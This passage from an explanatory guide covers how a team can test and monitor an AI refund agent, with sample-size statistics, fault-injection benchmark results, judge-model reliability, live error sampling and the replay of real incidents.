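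The team should also test on tasks as long as its own, because model rankings change with task length. GLM-4.5 Air was the best model on short tasks, at 94.9 percent, but fell to 66.7 percent on the longest, behind three others. Partial credit helps to compare agents that seldom finish a long task, but it is a poor measure for refunds, because an agent that reads every record correctly and then pays the wrong customer would get most of the marks.

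### How many runs are enough

Suppose the agent fails each run independently with probability p. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If the team sees no failures in n runs, it can rule out, at 95 percent confidence, any p for which this chance is below 5 percent. Setting (1 − p)^n to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n, as mentioned earlier.

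| Reliability to show | Runs needed with no failure | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 470 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 47,000 |

Simulated runs can be cheap. The pilot by Khanal and colleagues cost about a third of a cent per run, so 3,000 runs would have cost about $10, though stronger models cost far more. Finding 3,000 different cases is harder. If the shop runs 20 cases 150 times each, the results for the same case will tend to agree. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the formula for correlated sources shows that the 3,000 runs provide only as much information as about 40 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.1 to 7.5 percent. Running many different cases a few times each therefore provides more information about future refunds than running a few cases many times. Kraishan accounted for this correlation by resampling whole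 tasks, not single runs, when calculating the uncertainty.

Fault injection saves a great deal of testing when failures are rare. Suppose the nightly job leaves the discount out of one order in 200, and the agent accepts the wrong total in 60 of 100 runs with that fault injected. Multiplying the two rates gives an expected failure rate of 0.3 percent, or 60 of the shop's 20,000 refunds a quarter. A test on 300 ordinary refunds would have a 41 percent chance of showing no such failure. The result depends on an accurate estimate of how often the fault occurs, which has to come from live records.

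Testing cannot show that the rarest and most costly failures are rare enough. To show that the agent pays the wrong customer less than once in 10,000 refunds, the team would need 30,000 runs without that error, all resembling real refunds. It makes more sense for the harness to block any payment to a card that wasn't used to pay for the order, and for the team to test that rule as ordinary software.

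If the provider changes the model every month, the team needs new evidence every month. The shop handles about 6,700 refunds a month, so checking 3,000 by hand would mean reading almost half of them. With 300 runs after each change, the team can notice a large decline but may miss a smaller one that is still serious. If the failure rate rises from 0.1 to 0.5 percent, there is a 22 percent chance that all 300 runs succeed. A team that needs to show a 99.9 percent success rate should therefore keep a fixed version of the model for as long as the provider allows it, and delay each upgrade until the tests are done.

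### What an injected fault can prove

If the agent refunds $80 after the order tool returns a false total, the test shows that the false value spread, but not that the agent ignored evidence against it, because the agent may never have seen any. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this distinction matters across 1,191 runs of retail and airline tasks from *τ-bench*. It included only cases in which the agent could have found the contrary evidence in time through ordinary tool calls and had first solved the task when no fault was present.

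In one kind of fault, the airline's tool reported that it had changed a reservation when it had not. Anyone who read the reservation again would see the old flight. Agents relied on the false confirmation in 101 of 141 runs.

| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs that relied on the false confirmation |
|---|---|
| Before it first used the confirmation | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 |
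| Never | 57 |

Only the first 17 runs support the claim that agents relied on false information despite the evidence. In the other 84, the agents didn't look at the evidence, or looked too late. A team could make the harness read the reservation back for agents that don't look, but it would have to block the next action of agents that look and carry on anyway.

Agents differed greatly in how often they reread the reservation before using the confirmation. GPT-5.6 Luna always did, and it relied on the false confirmation in one of 29 runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never reread the reservation and relied on the false confirmation every time. Small details of the tools also mattered. In a separate comparison, agents relied on the false confirmation in all 115 runs, up from 76, after the researchers removed a cue that prompted them to reread the reservation.

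Agents also often accepted faulty data when they had seen the evidence against it. In another fault, the tool changed the date of a return flight to before the outbound flight. Both dates appeared in the same reply, yet agents accepted the impossible return date in all 149 runs.

He and colleagues also recommend separate scores for preventing an error, withdrawing it later and repairing its effects. In 26 of the 27 runs where agents saw the unchanged reservation too late, they no longer maintained the false claim at the end. That may be good enough when the error is only a message, but if the shop's agent refunds $80 and then apologises, the shop has still paid out the extra $8.

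### Why studies of tool faults disagree

Rabanser and colleagues found that tool faults hardly affected most agents, while *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found an average loss of about 30 percentage points across 21 models. The errors in *AgentRobustBench* were explicit and disappeared on a second try, so silent faults don't explain the larger loss.

The studies differ mainly in how many faults reached the agent and in what counted as success. Rabanser and colleagues retried most failed calls before the agent saw a fault, and they scored the final result. Zhou and colleagues made the first call fail in every run and scored only the agent's next turn. An agent that needed two turns to recover would pass Rabanser's test but fail Zhou's. The models also differed, and nearly all of those in *AgentRobustBench* had 32 billion parameters or fewer.

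| Study | Fault | What counted as success | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | Mostly loud, with automatic retries | The correct final result | Little loss for most models |
| Zhou and colleagues | Loud, on every first call | The right call on the next turn | A loss of about 30 points |
| Kraishan | Loud or quiet, once per run | The same final state as a clean run | A clear loss only when a tool disappeared |
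| *ToolMaze* | Quiet, on one call | Noticing the fault and finishing the task | Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 77 to 6 percent |

Under a strict definition of success, sensible behavior can also count as failure. Zhou and colleagues examined 808 failures of one small model. The model made a wrong call in 53 percent of them and no call in the other 47 percent, where it often said that the tool seemed to have failed and told the user to try again later. If the payment service is down, that may be the best reply the shop's agent can give. The test also gives full credit for repeating a call after permission is refused, although a real service would usually refuse again.

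A team that reads "robust to tool faults" in a model's documentation should find out whether the faults were visible, whether a retry could fix them, and how the testers scored an honest report of failure.

### Checking the judge

Software can compare a refund with the correct amount, but deciding whether an agent noticed a problem requires reading the transcript. Most studies use a second language model for this, and it makes mistakes too.

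Kraishan first asked the judge to sort responses into three kinds: no reaction, acknowledging the problem, and noticing it but explaining it away. The judge agreed poorly with a person, with a kappa of 0.47, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Most of the disagreements were about whether the agent had acknowledged the problem or explained it away. When Kraishan merged these two categories, kappa rose to 0.69. The judge's labels became more trustworthy, but they no longer made a distinction that the shop might care about.

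Mazumder and Lia found that their judge agreed with two people about as well as the people agreed with each other. It also gave identical labels each of the three times it scored the same runs. This is reassuring, but the judge could have repeated the same mistakes. Its labels sometimes conflicted with the fixed rules that decided whether a run passed, and Mazumder and Lia treat both the labels and the rules as fallible.

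He and colleagues gave judges the harder task of deciding whether an agent had relied on the false information. One judge received a description of the fault along with the transcript. It wrongly found reliance in 16 of 20 faulty runs in which the agent had not relied on the false information, but in only 5 of 32 runs without a fault. The judge seems to have reacted to the fault rather than to what the agent did about it. In the shop, such a judge might fail an agent that read $80, checked the payment record and correctly refunded $72. Three people applying written rules to the same kind of question agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.97.

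The team should therefore let software decide whatever it can and have people label a sample of the rest. That sample needs to include runs in which the agent handled a fault well, because a judge that performs well on runs without faults may still misjudge these.

### Failures without any fault

Fault injection can also draw attention away from more common problems, and a team that tests only with broken tools would miss them. The models that Khanal and colleagues tested failed almost half of the longest tasks even without a planted fault.

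Rewording a request can also cause failures, but the size of the effect varies widely between studies. Gupta's agents lost almost nine points when requests were reworded, and Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording did more harm than tool faults. In *AgentRobustBench*, typos and paraphrases lowered scores by less than five points. The tasks there usually require a single tool call, and an agent can still tell that a misspelled request for the weather needs the weather tool.

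The largest losses in *AgentRobustBench*, about 40 points, came from misleading information about working tools. For instance, models chose a tool because its name suggested it was cheap or fast, although its description listed a higher cost. In the shop, a developer who adds a second refund tool called "refund_fast" could cause more wrong refunds than an unreliable payment service.

The team should divide its effort according to how often each problem occurs. If 10 percent of customers write confusing requests and the agent mishandles one in 20 of them, those requests cause 100 wrong refunds a quarter. Missing discounts cause only 60, even though the agent handles them far worse.

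### What to track in live use

Test results go out of date as customers, records and models change, so the team also has to measure how the system performs on live refunds. Research offers little guidance on this yet, and Rabanser and colleagues list live monitoring, learning from incidents and retesting after model updates among the field's open questions.

The most important number is the share of correct refunds in a random sample of those that went out without review. Suppose staff check 300 of the month's 6,700 refunds against the payment records and find three wrong. The best estimate is then that 1 percent are wrong, or 67 a month, with a 95 percent range from about 14 to 190. The sample has to be random because staff who choose refunds that look odd will miss the plausible mistakes, which are the hardest to catch.

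The team can compare this estimate with the errors it later discovers through complaints, returned payments or the monthly accounts. If the sample implies about 67 wrong refunds and the team discovers only ten, most errors are going undetected. Complaints alone would undercount overpayments, because a customer who receives $8 too much has little reason to complain. For each late discovery, the team should record how long the error went unnoticed and which check should have caught it.

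The handover rate, the share of cases that go to staff, is easy to measure but can be misread. A fall from 5 to 2 percent is an improvement if the sampled refunds are as accurate as before. If the sampled errors rise at the same time, the agent or one of the checks has probably stopped detecting problems. A sudden increase in the handover rate often points to a fault elsewhere, such as a carrier that has stopped sending delivery updates.

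Kraishan advises teams to monitor what tools return as well as how often those tools report errors. Each day, the shop could count the orders whose total differs from the payment. The morning after the nightly job stopped copying discounts, this count would have jumped while the error rate stayed flat.

### Replaying real incidents

When the team finds a wrong refund, it can turn the case into a permanent test. For example, Mazumder and Lia's *AgentCheck* runs the agent once with working tools and records every response. It then runs the agent again with the recorded responses, changing exactly one. After the developer makes a fix, the software repeats the run with the same changed response to check whether the failure is gone.

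To replay the wrong refund for the lamp, the team would save the customer's message, the agent's instructions, the model version and everything the tools returned, including the false $80. It would also remove the customer's personal details. The agent may behave differently in the replay and make calls that nobody recorded. *AgentCheck* sends those calls to the real tools, so the team should connect it to a copy of the shop's systems that cannot move money.

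A single successful replay is weak evidence that a fix works, because the same agent can act differently from run to run. If the old version refunds $80 in only three runs out of ten, an ineffective fix has a 70 percent chance of passing one replay, but only a 4 percent chance of passing nine in a row. The team should also add cases that differ slightly from the incident, including some in which $80 is the right amount. Otherwise, a fix that stops the agent from relying on any order total would look like a success.

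Fixes can interfere with each other, so the team also has to rerun older tests. In Mazumder and Lia's experiment, Llama 3.3 70B handled three of ten timeout cases correctly. Automatic retries raised this to ten, but it fell to six when all the fixes were on. Retries also solved all ten cases of refused permission, probably because the planted refusal affected only one call. They did not help with stale data, where the score went from four to three. Mazumder and Lia therefore warn that a confirmed fix applies to one fault in one scenario and does not certify the agent in general.

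A collection of incidents also contains only the failures that somebody found. If nobody compares refunds with payments, the missing discount will never become a test. The team can find such cases by checking the random sample of ordinary refunds.
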